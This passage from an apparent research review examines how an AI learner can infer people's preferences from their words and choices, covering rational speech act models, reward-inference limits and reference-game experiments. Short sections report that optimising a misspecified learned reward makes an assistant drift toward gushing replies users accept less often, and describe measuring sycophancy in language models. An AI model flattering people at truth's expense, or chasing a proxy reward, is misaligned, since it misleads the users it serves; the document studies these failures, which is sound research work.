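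Speakers can lack options too. Suppose a host has already bought tickets and invites a guest in front of the office, and the guest feels unable to refuse. A learner that models the guest as free to refuse starts with even odds that the guest values the evening at 1 or at −1, with staying in worth 0. With β = 1, one yes raises the probability that the guest wants to go to 73%, and three such yeses raise it to 95%. The probability should stay at 50%, because the guest would have said yes either way.

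Freedman and colleagues simulated errors of this kind on four grids. A simulated person demonstrated the best route available to them, and a robot inferred from it how much the person minded lava and delay. The researchers then measured how much reward the robot lost compared with a robot that knew the person's real options.

| Was the best route available to the person? | Robot's assumed options | Average loss |
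|---|---|---|
| Yes | Omit some real options | 0.04 |
| Yes | Include all real options and some false ones | −0.04 |
| Yes | Omit some real options and include some false ones | −0.001 |
| No | Include all real options and some false ones | 0.23 |
| No | Omit some real options and include some false ones | 2.06 |

A negative loss means that the error helped. The median loss was zero in every row, so the high average in the last row comes from a few large losses, the worst of which was 24.7.

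These disasters happen when the person's choice is the one they like least among the options the robot thinks they had. Suppose a host asks a shy guest whether they'd like to come for dinner or stay for the whole weekend. The guest would rather not come at all, but says "dinner". A robot that missed the question assumes the options were dinner, a quick coffee or nothing. Dinner is the longest of these visits, so the robot concludes that the guest wants as much company as possible, when they want as little as possible. If the robot had included the weekend among the options, it would have known that the guest had turned down a longer visit.

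Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest erring towards a large assumed set of choices. This would help the assistant with the shy guest but not with the guest at the office, where the learner's mistake was to include a refusal that the guest didn't feel able to make. They also proved that errors cancel out on average if the person would make the same choice from either of two sets and the robot is equally likely to mistake either set for the other. A learner that always assumes people felt free to refuse errs in only one direction, so this result does not guarantee that its errors will cancel out.

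### Why behaviour alone cannot settle the question

Knowing the speaker's options would still not be enough to infer their reward. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person as a reward function, R, and a planner, p, which turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's rationality, habits and biases. The learner observes only the behaviour, p(R), and has to work out R from it.

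They proved that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour. The proof takes one line: choose a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward. Like Christiano's learner, this one already has a complete table of what the person would do, so more observation doesn't help. At least five pairs fit the guest's answer:

| What the guest wants | How the guest chooses |
|---|---|
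| Nothing in particular | Says "yeah, sure" to friends out of habit |
| To say "yeah, sure", for its own sake | Does whatever they want most |
| To avoid saying "yeah, sure" | Does whatever they want least |
| To stay in, but even more to avoid refusing a friend | Usually does what they want |
| To go out, but even more to refuse a friend | Usually does the opposite of what they want |

The last two rows make identical predictions. In the earlier example, accepting was worth −1 to the guest and refusing −3, and with β = 1 the guest accepted 88% of the time. If we change the rewards to 1 and 3 and set β to −1, the guest still accepts 88% of the time. Noisy rationality excludes this possibility only because it assumes that β is not negative.

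Most people would choose the fourth row, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity cannot justify that choice. They measure the simplicity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Given the simplest pair that fits the behaviour, a few extra instructions can apply its planner to its reward function, which gives the behaviour itself. A few more turn the behaviour into a planner that ignores rewards, as in the first row, or into a reward for doing exactly what the person does, as in the second. Reversing the signs in the second row gives the third. So the programs for these three explanations are never much longer than the shortest program for any explanation. Reversing the signs also turns the fourth row into the fifth, so those two are about equally simple.

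Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex than the strange ones, because it has to specify which parts of the behaviour are mistakes. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full explanation of their behaviour would have to include how large this error was and why it seemed to be greater for chocolate than for wine.

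This conjecture is the weakest part of the argument. A complicated explanation can still be the shortest way to generate the behaviour, especially if people work roughly as it describes. Physicists face a similar choice between laws of nature and a bare list of events, and few conclude that simplicity is useless as a guide. But the problem of reversed signs doesn't depend on the conjecture. If each extra bit of program halves an explanation's probability, and reversing the signs adds three bits, the odds between the two explanations are only 8 to 1. Which of them is shorter depends on the programming language.

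Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to point out that whatever a machine does without knowing the reward function, there is some reward function for which its loss is at least half the greatest possible loss.

Opposite desires can also explain the same action, even when the person is rational. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice calls with a strong hand in a poker game against Bob. She may want Bob's money and think she will probably win. Or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he has the better cards. In practice, we could learn which she wants by watching her play when she knows Bob's cards, but they argue that interpreting people this way already assumes a great deal about them.

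### Why asking does not solve it

Asking people what they want isn't enough to solve this problem, as Armstrong's blog post *Normative assumptions* explains. In its example, someone has an even chance of receiving a sword or an iPhone as a present. If they get the sword they say "I'm happy with my gift", and if they get the iPhone they say they're unhappy with it. Their answers suggest that they wanted the sword, but saying "I'm happy with my gift" is also an action and may have a reward of its own. If the person is rational, their behaviour shows only that they would rather say they're happy after receiving the sword and unhappy after receiving the iPhone, not which present they wanted.

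To get further, the learner needs what Armstrong calls a normative assumption, which favours one planner-reward pair over another even though both predict the same behaviour. No observation could supply such an assumption. One candidate is that people's expressions of regret are accurate. The learner can then conclude that the person wanted the sword, though the person might also have meant to lie about it and failed. If the person can also influence which present arrives, and repeatedly tries to get the sword, preferring simpler explanations starts to help, because an explanation in which they are competent at getting presents but incompetent at lying needs a more complicated planner.

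How far such statements can be trusted depends on the setting. Armstrong asks whether the person is speaking in private or to a beloved but formal relative who has just given them the present. The same doubt applies to the guest who says "yeah, sure" to a friend's face. An assumption that people mean what they say would need exceptions for invitations, gifts and many other situations.

In a follow-up post, also called *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong points out that asking people which of their statements to believe would only give the learner more statements of the same kind. If other people label the lies, the learner has to rely on those people's words and biases.

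The follow-up post also considers how people distinguish a bias from a value. If a buyer offers more after hearing a high but irrelevant number, Armstrong would call this a bias. He is less sure if the buyer offers more because the seller has paid them a compliment, and he considers the change perfectly rational if the exchange will be broadcast. The guest's reluctance to refuse could be a bias that an assistant should help them overcome, or could reflect how much they value the friendship. The assistant would decline the invitation in the first case and accept it in the second, even though the guest's behaviour might be identical.

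### What modest assumptions can recover

Despite their negative result, Armstrong and Mindermann expect that a few assumptions about planners and rewards, together with enough data, might be sufficient to infer a person's reward. They think people must already share such assumptions, because people often agree about what others want.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, assume that a learner with the correct model of the person could identify the reward, which sets aside Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. They then ask how much harm a slightly wrong model does. As a worst case, for settings with a continuous range of actions, they show how to construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose inferred reward is badly wrong. The construction is contrived, because it changes the person's behaviour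 at precisely the actions that the learner happens to observe.

Under a further condition, they proved a reassuring bound:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence between the person's behaviour and the model

The condition is that the log probability of each action is a strongly concave function of the reward parameters, and c measures how strongly it curves. Roughly, once an action becomes less likely as a reward rises, raising the reward further cannot make it more likely again. For example, if chocolate improves enough that a person favours it over vanilla, improving it further won't make them switch back.

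Their experiments agreed with the bound. They simulated people who underestimated chance, were short-sighted or were still learning a task, and recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they moved far enough sideways. The learner's estimate of where the landing pad was became steadily more accurate as the researchers shifted its model of the player from a near-perfect pilot towards an imitation of these players.

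Conversation could break the condition. Suppose reluctant guests say "yeah, sure" to be polite, mildly interested guests say "sounds good", and very keen guests say "yeah, sure" to seem cool. As interest rises, "yeah, sure" becomes less likely and then more likely again. The bound is also of little use when the model is far from the truth. For example, the guest who values the evening at −1 but hates refusing accepts 88% of invitations, while a learner that ignores the cost of refusing would predict 27% for anyone who values the evening at −1.

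Knowing what kind of mistakes people make helps a learner infer their rewards. *Human irrationality* (2021) found in simulations that irrational behaviour sometimes made rewards easier to infer, provided the learner knew the type of irrationality. Wrongly assuming noisy rationality harmed inference far more than the irrationality itself did. In one example, a short-sighted person heads for a small reward nearby because they can't see a larger one further away, and the learner concludes that the small reward must be almost as good. A guest might likewise accept an invitation to a dull evening because refusing would be awkward now and the evening is still days away. A learner that didn't allow for short-sightedness would think the guest was looking forward to it.

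*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) relaxes earlier work's assumption that people already know what is best for them. It considers a person who is still finding out, such as someone discovering which films they like, and compares two assumptions about how that person learns. One is that they are a "no-regret" learner, who may make any mistakes as long as their average loss compared with the best choice shrinks towards zero. An observer can do almost as well as this person by copying their latest choice, but no method can reliably recover how much they value the alternatives. For example, if someone has settled on always ordering tea, the observer can't tell whether they find coffee slightly worse or revolting.

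The other assumption is that the person keeps choosing noisily, by the formula with a known β, while their estimates of the rewards become accurate. How often they still choose the option they like less then shows how strongly they prefer the other. If they eventually order tea 73% of the time and coffee 27%, and β = 1, the gap between the rewards is log(73/27), or about 1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that an observer who counts choices in this way can recover the rewards, once it fixes their sum. The stronger assumption therefore gives more information, but a wrong β would give the wrong gap. Someone new to a country, who accepts unwanted invitations until they learn how to decline politely, might satisfy the weaker assumption but not the stronger one.

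Skalse and Abate worked out exactly which departures from several common behavioural models still allow correct inference of the reward. But they expect some ambiguity about the reward will always remain, except perhaps in very narrow domains.

### When people know that someone is learning

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning is a game in which a human and a robot share a reward function that only the human knows. Unlike the person in the settings described so far, the human has to care what the robot concludes. The human therefore has a reason to act informatively, and the robot has a reason to learn from what the human does. A user talking to their own diary assistant is in roughly this position, but a guest talking to a host may want to conceal something.

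Milli and Dragan distinguish two ways to play each role:

- A literal human acts to get reward directly.
- A literal robot assumes that the human is literal.
- A pedagogic human chooses actions that will teach the literal robot.
- A pedagogic robot assumes that the human is pedagogic.

Suppose a robot is trying to learn whether it may walk on the grass, and sees a person take the pavement. If grass is allowed, a literal human is equally likely to walk on either, while a pedagogic human always walks on the grass to show that it's allowed. Starting from even odds, a robot that assumes the person is literal concludes that grass has a two-thirds chance of being forbidden, while a robot that assumes the person is pedagogic is certain that it is. If the person was just walking to work, this certainty is unjustified. A listener can likewise read too much into "some" if the speaker wasn't trying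 to be informative.

Milli and Dragan proved that the four pairings always rank in the same order. Let U(H, R) be the payoff that the human and the robot share, with L for literal and P for pedagogic:

U(P, P) ≥ U(P, L) ≥ U(L, L) ≥ U(L, P)

The proof has three steps:

1. The pedagogic robot is by definition the best partner for a pedagogic human, so replacing it with a literal robot cannot raise the payoff.
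2. The pedagogic human does at least as well with a literal robot as the literal human does, because teaching is by definition an improvement on acting literally with that robot.
3. The literal robot is the best partner for a literal human, so replacing it with a pedagogic robot cannot raise the payoff.

A literal robot with a pedagogic human therefore does at least as well as a pedagogic robot with a literal human. Milli and Dragan conclude that the literal assumption is safer. It is safer in the worst case but may not be better on average. Suppose the four payoffs, in the order above, are 100, 60, 55 and 50. A pedagogic robot then scores 40 points more than a literal one with each person who teaches and 5 points less with each person who doesn't, so it does better on average if more than one person in nine teaches.

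In the earlier data from sixty people, the literal robot did at least as well as the pedagogic robot even with people who were trying to teach, which is stronger support for the literal robot than the theorem provides. The pedagogic robot was more accurate with simulated teachers, so the real teachers must have departed from the model, partly because some of them acted literally. The literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of the people playing only for points, but the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70.0% of the people asked to teach.

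When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with that mixture of teachers, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The pedagogic robot was still more accurate, so the mixture can't fully explain the result with real people. Milli and Dragan conclude that people also depart from the model in ways they did not identify, and that the literal robot is more robust to these departures. People have far more practice informing each other with words than with moves on a grid, so the pedagogic assumption might work better for speech.

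### Predicting words and inferring wants

To explain why a model that predicted the teachers' moves better did not help the pedagogic robot, Milli and Dragan score a model m in two ways. Let θ be what each person wants and x what they do:

predictive likelihood = product over people of m(x | θ)

inferential likelihood = product over people of m(x | θ)P(θ) / Σ m(x | θ′)P(θ′)

The sum is over everything the person might want. For the nine guests who received a Saturday invitation, model A had the higher predictive likelihood and model B the higher inferential likelihood. Six of those guests gave a prompt yes or a no, and under both models, either answer shows with certainty what the guest wants. The inferential likelihood therefore depends only on the three hesitant guests, and is (1/2)³ for model A and (1/3)(2/3)² for model B. Model A's predictive advantage comes largely from better predicting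 how often reluctant guests say no, which doesn't affect the inference because a no already shows what the guest wants.

Researchers could choose models by their inferential likelihood instead, though Milli and Dragan warn that the sum in the denominator makes it much harder to compute. Researchers would also need to know what each guest really wanted, which a recording of the invitation doesn't show.

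A learned reward can also look accurate until a machine starts to pursue it. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) analyses this problem for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method of training a language model to produce answers that a reward learned from people's ratings scores highly. It supposes that the learned reward combines how acceptable an answer truly is, q, with a feature, s, that raters' choices happened to favour:

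r = αq + (1 − α)s

Training then multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(r/λ), where a smaller λ means that the machine pursues the learned reward harder.

Suppose an assistant drafts replies to invitations. Users would accept a plain reply 80% of the time and a gushing one 60% of the time. Warm replies did well in the ratings, so the learned reward gives the gushing reply a bonus, with s = 1 for gushing and 0 for plain. Before training, the assistant writes each reply half the time, and users accept 70% of its drafts. With α = 0.5 and λ = 0.2, training raises the share of gushing replies to 88%, which lowers acceptance to 62%.

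## Laboratory tests of the utility-maximising speaker

To test the RSA model, psychologists need to know what the speaker is trying to achieve, so they usually use a reference game. Two people see the same few objects, the speaker picks a word for one of them, and the listener works out which object the speaker meant.

Frank and Goodman (2012) ran the best-known test, reported in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*. If a speaker says "blue" to pick out one object from a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, the word rules out the green square. A listener who considers the speaker's choice of word should also lean towards the blue square, because a speaker who meant the blue circle could have said "circle".

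With α = 1 and no costs, the RSA speaker chooses each true word with probability inversely proportional to the number of objects it fits. "Circle" fits one object and "blue" fits two, so a speaker who means the blue circle says "blue" a third of the time. A speaker who means the blue square says "blue" half the time, because "square" also fits two objects. If the listener initially considers the two blue objects equally likely, hearing "blue" raises the probability of the blue square to (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/3), or 60%.

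Some objects stand out more than others, so they are rarely all equally likely to be the one a speaker means. Frank and Goodman therefore divided their participants into three groups. Speakers bet on which word they would use for a given object. Listeners heard a word and bet on which object it referred to. A salience group also bet on an object, but knew only that the speaker had used a word they didn't understand. Frank and Goodman used the salience group's bets as the model's starting probabilities.

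The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the speakers' bets and 0.99 with the listeners'. Some of those predictions were easy, since anyone who hears "green" will choose the only green object. When Frank and Goodman removed all predictions of 0% and 100%, the correlation for listeners was 0.87.

### A literal rival

A good fit doesn't show that listeners were thinking about the speaker. Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues (2021), in *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games*, re-examined the original displays. In about a third of them the word fitted only one object, and in about 40% reasoning could not resolve the ambiguity. Only about 17% were like the "blue" example, where thinking about the speaker lets the listener pick out one object.

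Sikos and colleagues compared RSA with a literal listener that chooses by salience alone among the objects the word fits. In their first experiment, 3,374 people played one round each, as speakers, listeners or members of a salience group. The speakers behaved much as RSA predicts, with a correlation of 0.93 between its predictions and their choices. For the listeners, when predictions of 0% and 100% are left out, the correlation was 0.61 for the literal model and 0.52 for RSA.

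The speakers' choices are worth looking at more closely. One type of display contained a blue boot, a blue mitt and a green boot.

| Object the speaker had to pick out | Chose the colour word | Chose the shape word | RSA's prediction for the colour word, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue boot | 32% | 68% | 50% |
| Blue mitt | 6% | 94% | 33% |
| Green boot | 90% | 10% | 67% |

RSA gets the order right, which is enough for a high correlation, but the speakers were much more informative than it predicts. When only one of the two words identified the object, they chose that word about 92% of the time, which corresponds to an α of about 3.5. They also favoured shape words when the two words were equally informative. Sikos and colleagues suggest that people find it more natural to refer to an object with a noun than with an adjective.

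We can use these figures to work out how a listener ought to interpret the words. If all three objects are equally likely to be the target, "blue" should mean the blue boot with probability 0.32 / (0.32 + 0.06), or 84%. Real listeners came nowhere near this:

| Word heard | RSA, α = 1, equal salience | Calculated from real speakers | Listeners, experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
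| "Blue" | 60% | 84% | 49% | 64% | 61% |
| "Boot" | 60% | 87% | 46% | 45% | 37% |

(The figures show how often the listener chooses the blue boot.)

In experiment 3, Sikos and colleagues told participants that they had to choose correctly to disarm a villain's bomb. Participants found this version more engaging, but they didn't reason more like the model. Across all three experiments, listeners showed signs of thinking about the speaker only when they heard a colour word with a display like this one.

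Listeners sometimes chose the most salient object when the model predicted a different choice. One display contained two identical blue boots and a blue mitt. A speaker who meant the mitt could have said "mitt", so under the model "blue" should refer to the boots. But 79% of listeners chose the mitt, which stood out.

These results are a problem for RSA as a theory of listeners, but less of a problem for value learning. A value learner takes the listener's place, but it doesn't have to interpret words the way human listeners do. In this game, the speakers' words carried more information than human listeners extracted from them, and a learner with an accurate speaker model could have used that extra information.

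### When words fit by degrees

Most words that people use about their wants, such as "fun" or "fine", are less clear-cut than "blue" applied to a boot. Shen, Hofer and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing Models of Associative Meaning*, studied words of this kind with a simplified version of the board game Codenames. The speaker sees a few nouns and chooses an adjective to lead the listener to two of them. No adjective is strictly true of a noun like "history", so the players have to rely on association.

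Shen and colleagues first compared several measures of association and found that how often the adjective and noun occur together in books usually predicted people's choices best. They then used this measure in a literal model, in which a player chooses whatever has the strongest association, and in pragmatic models, in which the player also reasons about the other player. For this last experiment, they picked the scenarios for which the predictions of the two kinds of model differed most.

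The literal model's top choice matched the most common human answer in 74% of cases for listeners and 65% for speakers. The best pragmatic model did so in 55% and 50%, and guessing would do so in 33%.

In one scenario, the pair that best fit the clue "dying" was "history" and "performance". But the pragmatic listener model chose "wedding" and "performance", because the clue "violent" fit the first pair even better and a speaker who meant that pair would have said "violent". Shen and colleagues acknowledge that people may be unwilling to override an obvious association for such a weak reason. They deliberately selected cases like this, so we can't use the result to estimate how often the pragmatic models would fail in ordinary talk. It does show that speakers who are informative about coloured boots may not be when the differences between words are subtle. A speaker and listener drawn at random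 from this experiment would have succeeded only 39% of the time, so a clever clue would often have failed.

### How people reach the right answer

Averages can hide large differences between people. *The Dynamics of Pragmatics* (Mayn, 2026) reports several experiments in which Mayn and Vera Demberg looked at individual players and asked them to explain their choices. The experiments used a reference game by Michael Franke and Judith Degen in which the speaker can send only certain messages. In the version with coloured shapes, these are "red", "green", "circle" and "triangle", but not "blue" or "square".

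| Trial | Objects | Message | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Red square, red triangle, blue circle | "Red" | Red square |
| Complex | Red circle, red triangle, blue circle | "Red" | Red circle |

On the simple trial, "red" is the only message that fits the red square, while the red triangle could also have been called "triangle". A listener who hears "red" can therefore choose correctly even by assuming that the speaker picks at random among true messages. That assumption doesn't help on the complex trial, where two messages fit each red object. Only this trial requires the reasoning that RSA attributes to listeners. The listener has to realise that a helpful speaker would have used "triangle" for the red triangle, because "triangle" fits nothing else, but that "circle" would not have identified the red circle, because there is also a blue one.

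Franke and Degen's participants chose the right object on 77% of simple trials but only 57% of complex ones, where guessing would get about half right. The objects in their game were monsters and robots wearing hats and scarves. Mayn and Demberg repeated the game with 57 people and asked them to explain their choice on one simple trial. Of the correct answers on that trial, 27.5% came from a strategy other than the intended reasoning. Most of these participants had chosen the creature that looked most like the message, for instance because its hat pointed the same way. Many of them had nearly perfect scores on simple trials, so their scores alone would have made them look like skilled reasoners.

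Mayn and Demberg then let the speaker send every possible message, so reasoning could not identify the answer on simple trials. Participants who relied on resemblance and similar strategies still chose the "right" object 89% of the time. With plain shapes and colours, these strategies almost disappeared, and participants' scores matched their explanations much better.

Even so, when people in four experiments explained their answer to a complex trial, 90 said they had guessed and only 52 gave roughly the explanation RSA would. These explanations aren't fully reliable, because people may think of a good reason only after choosing. But the scores also fell mainly into three groups: people who guessed on both kinds of trial, people who could solve only the simple ones, and people who could solve both. In a larger study, people who did well on logic puzzles or on tests of understanding other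 people's minds did better at the game, but working memory made no detectable difference.

Duff, Mayn and Demberg (2025), in *An ACT-R model of resource-rational performance in a pragmatic reference game*, suggest that listeners are saving effort. Their simulated listener first tries a literal interpretation, which takes about a second. If that leaves a tie, it can try more demanding strategies, which take about four seconds. If it stops before resolving the tie, it guesses. The simulation reproduces the gap between simple and complex trials and the advantage of good problem-solvers. It also improves with practice, from 72% to 95% accuracy, but it performs better overall than real people.

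This account still holds that people maximise something, but it counts the effort of thinking as part of what they maximise. Almost any failure can be explained away by adding a penalty for effort, but Duff and colleagues took their processing times from an established theory of cognition, so their model also predicts how long people should take and where they should look. They have not yet tested those predictions.

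The variation is mostly among listeners. Duff and colleagues note that Franke and Degen could describe speakers well with a single strategy. This is encouraging for value learning, which depends on the speaker.

### Saying more than necessary

Real speakers say more than the basic model predicts, as in Monroe and Potts's example of the man with the long beard and sweater. Sikos and colleagues mention a version of RSA that can account for such descriptions with graded meanings, like those of the guest's remarks about the fish. The redundant detail is then useful because the listener might misjudge one of the features.

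Suppose someone asks for a small blue mug that stands beside a large blue one and a large red one. Size is hard to judge, so a literal listener gives "small" a fit of 0.8 to the small mug and 0.2 to each large one. Colour is easier to judge, so "blue" has a fit of 0.95 to the blue mugs and 0.05 to the red one. When the speaker uses both words, we multiply the two fits for each mug.

| Description | Small blue mug | Large blue mug | Large red mug | Chance of the right mug |
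|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Small" | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 67% |
| "Small blue" | 0.76 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 79% |

If the words had strict meanings, both descriptions would identify the mug with certainty and "blue" would add nothing. Here "blue" is worth adding if the penalty for an extra word is below log(0.79/0.67), or about 0.17. An extra word would help much less if colour were enough to identify the mug and size were redundant. With a small blue mug, a small red one and a large red one, "blue" alone gives the right mug a 90% chance and "small blue" gives it 94%, so "small" is worth adding only if the penalty is below about 0.04. This explanation therefore predicts that people should add unnecessary colours more readily than unnecessary sizes, which a theory of mere wordiness wouldn't predict.

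A listener can't always tell whether an extra word is meant to draw a contrast. "Pick up the tall cup" normally suggests that there is also a short cup, and listeners look at the tall cup sooner when a short one is present. *A model of rational interlocutors* reviews two experiments in which the speaker kept adding unnecessary words and calling things by the wrong names, and this effect disappeared. The same uncertainty arises when a user asks a diary assistant for "a quiet dinner on Friday". The user may be ruling out noisy restaurants, or may always describe dinner that way.

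### Fitting the politeness model

In reference games, the speaker has no reason to be anything but clear. Yoon and colleagues tested their politeness model with short stories in which, for example, someone has baked a cake and asks the speaker how it tasted. Participants learned what the speaker thought of the cake and whether the speaker wanted to be informative, kind, or both. They then chose what the speaker would say from four descriptive words and their negations. When the cake was bad and the speaker wanted to be both informative and kind, participants tended to choose indirect answers such as "not amazing".

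Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, report the parameter values that best fitted these answers. One parameter, φ, is the balance the speaker wants to appear to strike, from 0 (pure kindness) to 1 (pure informativeness). Another is the share of the speaker's total weight placed on appearing that way rather than on actually informing or pleasing the listener.

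| Speaker's stated aim | Balance to be seen to strike, φ | Weight on being seen that way |
|---|---|---|
| Be informative | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Be kind | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Both | 0.36 | 0.54 |

Here, unusually, we know the aim that the model is supposed to recover. The weights on informing and on pleasing followed the stated aims, as they should. But φ hardly distinguishes a speaker who wants only to be kind from one who wants to be kind and informative. Surprisingly, appearances also got the most weight when the speaker's stated aim was to inform. People's word choices alone can't show whether they care about looking honest when they have to criticise a cake, or whether this part of the model is fitting some feature of those choices unrelated to appearances.

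Murthy and colleagues gave almost the same stories to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI language models available in early 2025, and used the politeness model to estimate how each weighed kindness against information. By default, φ was about 0.2 higher for the versions that reasoned before answering than for those that didn't, so their answers leaned more towards information. Instructions to be informative or kind changed the language models' answers in the expected directions, and much more than they changed people's.

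The researchers also looked for a pattern that might indicate sycophancy, meaning flattery at the expense of truth. They expected this pattern to combine weight on appearing kind with little weight on actually informing or pleasing the listener. Models told to make someone feel good showed this pattern, and a small amount of reasoning made it stronger. In a separate test, they followed smaller open models through training on human or synthetic feedback. Most of the change in the weights came in the first quarter of training, and the choice of starting model seemed to matter more than the choice of feedback.

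These weights are a compact way to compare systems, but the check on them was fairly weak. Murthy and colleagues showed that the fitted values predicted held-out answers better than randomly chosen values did (average squared error of 0.03 against 0.06). They did not compare the politeness model with a simpler one, whereas Sikos and colleagues had done so for reference games. The fit would also look the same if a language model had only learned which phrases people use for bad cakes, without weighing anything.

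### Adjusting to the other person

The same words can deserve different interpretations depending on who says them. *A model of rational interlocutors* brings together experiments in which people adjusted to a partner they thought less competent in the language. Listeners relied less on that partner's exact words. When they heard "the mother gave the candle the daughter" in a strong foreign accent, they were more likely to assume that the speaker had left out "to". They were also more forgiving of the sentence "some people have noses with two nostrils" when they believed that the writer had a strong accent. In another study, a speaker looked in a fridge and mentioned the bananas and apples but not the pears. Participants were about twice as likely to attribute the omission to inability when the speaker was non-native.

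People put more effort into speaking to a less competent partner. They give fuller descriptions to younger children and to adults who are learning the language, and they reuse these partners' own expressions more. They treat machines similarly. In one experiment, people reused a computer's words more often when its start-up screen presented it as basic rather than advanced, and in another they spoke more slowly to a voice assistant.

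The paper proposes that speakers and listeners use the same mental model of their partner: what the partner is likely to say, how reliably their words match their meaning, and how much they know. This would explain why the same belief about a partner leads listeners to discount the partner's words and speakers to put more effort into their own. The evidence comes from separate studies of speaking and listening, and the unified model itself still needs testing. But the findings are already a reason not to use a single α for everyone when learning values. They also mean that a speaker model fitted to conversations between people may be wrong about the same people when they talk to an assistant, especially if they think the assistant is unintelligent.

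### What the games hold fixed

Reference games are a good test of whether people can choose effective words for a known purpose. The experimenter tells the speaker which object to identify, so the speaker's goal is known. The experimenter also supplies the list of possible words, so nobody has to guess what else the speaker could have said. When a guest responds to a real invitation, the guest's purpose has to be inferred, and the guest can also hesitate, change the subject or ask who else is coming.

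Most of these games are also very short. Participants in the first experiment by Sikos and colleagues earned 33 cents and typically spent 12 seconds on the main task, with a partner called Robert who had no history with them. They couldn't ask Robert what he meant, and he couldn't correct himself. Games with many rounds give people practice, but the partner usually still doesn't respond to anything they do.

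The politeness experiments come closer to the Saturday invitation because they include feelings. But the participants were choosing words for a character in a story. They had been told the character's aim and would never meet the person who baked the cake. Their answers show how people think a kind or honest person talks. Someone who refuses a friend's invitation may have to deal with the friend's disappointment for weeks, and these experiments don't estimate how many unwanted evenings out that person would accept to avoid it.

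## Experiments that infer preferences from language

To test whether a model can infer people's preferences from what they say, researchers need to know those preferences already. Many therefore assign preferences to each participant, record what the participant says, and check whether a model can recover the assigned preferences from the words.

### A flight-booking game

*Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried, Klein and Dragan, 2022) uses a flight-booking game to infer people's preferences from how they refer to what they want. A customer who asks for "the JetBlue flight" could instead have asked for "the expensive flight". A learner that used only the choice of flight might infer that the customer likes expensive JetBlue flights. The wording suggests that the airline mattered to them, but leaves open whether they would rather pay less.

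Their speaker model mixes two ways of choosing words:

P(u | θ, M) = α × P_action(u | θ, M) + (1 − α) × P_reward(u | θ)

Here u is the utterance, θ is the set of weights the customer gives to features such as airline and price, and M is the set of flights on offer. P_action describes a speaker who wants the right flight now, and who finds the best flight and favours words that would lead a listener to it. P_reward describes a speaker who says what they like in general, whatever is on offer. The parameter α measures how "nearsighted" the speaker is, and Lin and colleagues set it to 0.5. The learner uses Bayes' rule to infer the weights from the words, and updates its estimate with each new utterance.

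Suppose the best flight is both the cheapest and the only JetBlue one, and the customer cares about either price or airline, with equal probability. A purely nearsighted customer would say "the JetBlue one" half the time in either case, so the learner would learn nothing from it. A customer describing their tastes might name the feature they care about 90% of the time. With α = 0.5, which weights the two behaviours equally, a customer who cares about the airline says "the JetBlue one" 70% of the time, and one who cares about price says it 30% of the time. On hearing it, the learner therefore becomes 70% confident that the customer cares about the airline.

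Only the action half of this model assumes, as RSA does, that speakers choose words for their effect on a listener. The reward half is a neural network that Lin and colleagues trained on what players said, so it reflects how people with given preferences tend to talk, whatever their reasons. They also tried adding reasoning about a listener to this half, but it didn't help.

The researchers collected the data by pairing online workers as customer and assistant. Each customer received eight random weights between −1 and 1. In the first round, both players saw three flights and the customer described the best one. In later rounds, the assistant saw three new flights and could either guess or ask for another description. A correct guess earned 25 points, a wrong one lost 100 and asking lost 20, so guessing gained points on average only if the assistant was more than 80% sure. The workers produced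 2,568 utterances in 813 games. Some customers only pointed out a flight ("i like the flight that is $64"), some described their tastes ("anything but american"), and many did both ("one stop that is short").

In the test, a model estimated the weights and then chose one flight from each of 1,000 new sets of three. Held-out accuracy is how often it chose the best flight under the true weights. Guessing would give 33%.

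| Learner | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|
| Action half only | 52.8% |
| Reward half only | 57.8% |
| Full model | 59.1% |
| Knows two of the eight weights exactly, nothing about the rest | 51.5% |
| Knows three of the eight weights exactly, nothing about the rest | 60.2% |

The full model was significantly better than either half, but the reward half alone came within 1.3 points of it. The model could therefore get most of its accuracy from learned habits of description, without assuming that customers choose words to get a flight booked. Working back from a speaker model did help, as two versions that mapped words directly to weights scored only 53.6% and 52.7%.

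The two halves helped at different times. Descriptions were especially useful early on, because customers tended to mention the features they felt most strongly about. Later, customers often repeated themselves, while each new choice of flight gave fresh evidence about all the features. A learner that could always pick the more accurate half would have scored 62.9%.

Several conditions favoured the model. The customers knew exactly what they were supposed to want and had no reason to hide it. The learner also had the distribution from which the researchers drew the weights, so its estimate of how common each preference was couldn't be wrong, unlike that of the learner with the nine guests. With real travellers, the learner would need an accurate estimate of how many care about price.

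The researchers also paid both players to cooperate, with a bonus of 20 cents for every 25 points, and customers could turn down a flight without worrying about offending anyone. The evaluation used the 91 games with the highest scores, where the customer and assistant had understood each other best, so the model might do worse with customers who explain themselves badly. The experiment is good evidence that words can reveal preferences when speakers are trying to reveal them, but much weaker evidence that they can reveal what a guest wants when replying to a friend's invitation.

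### Instructions and descriptions

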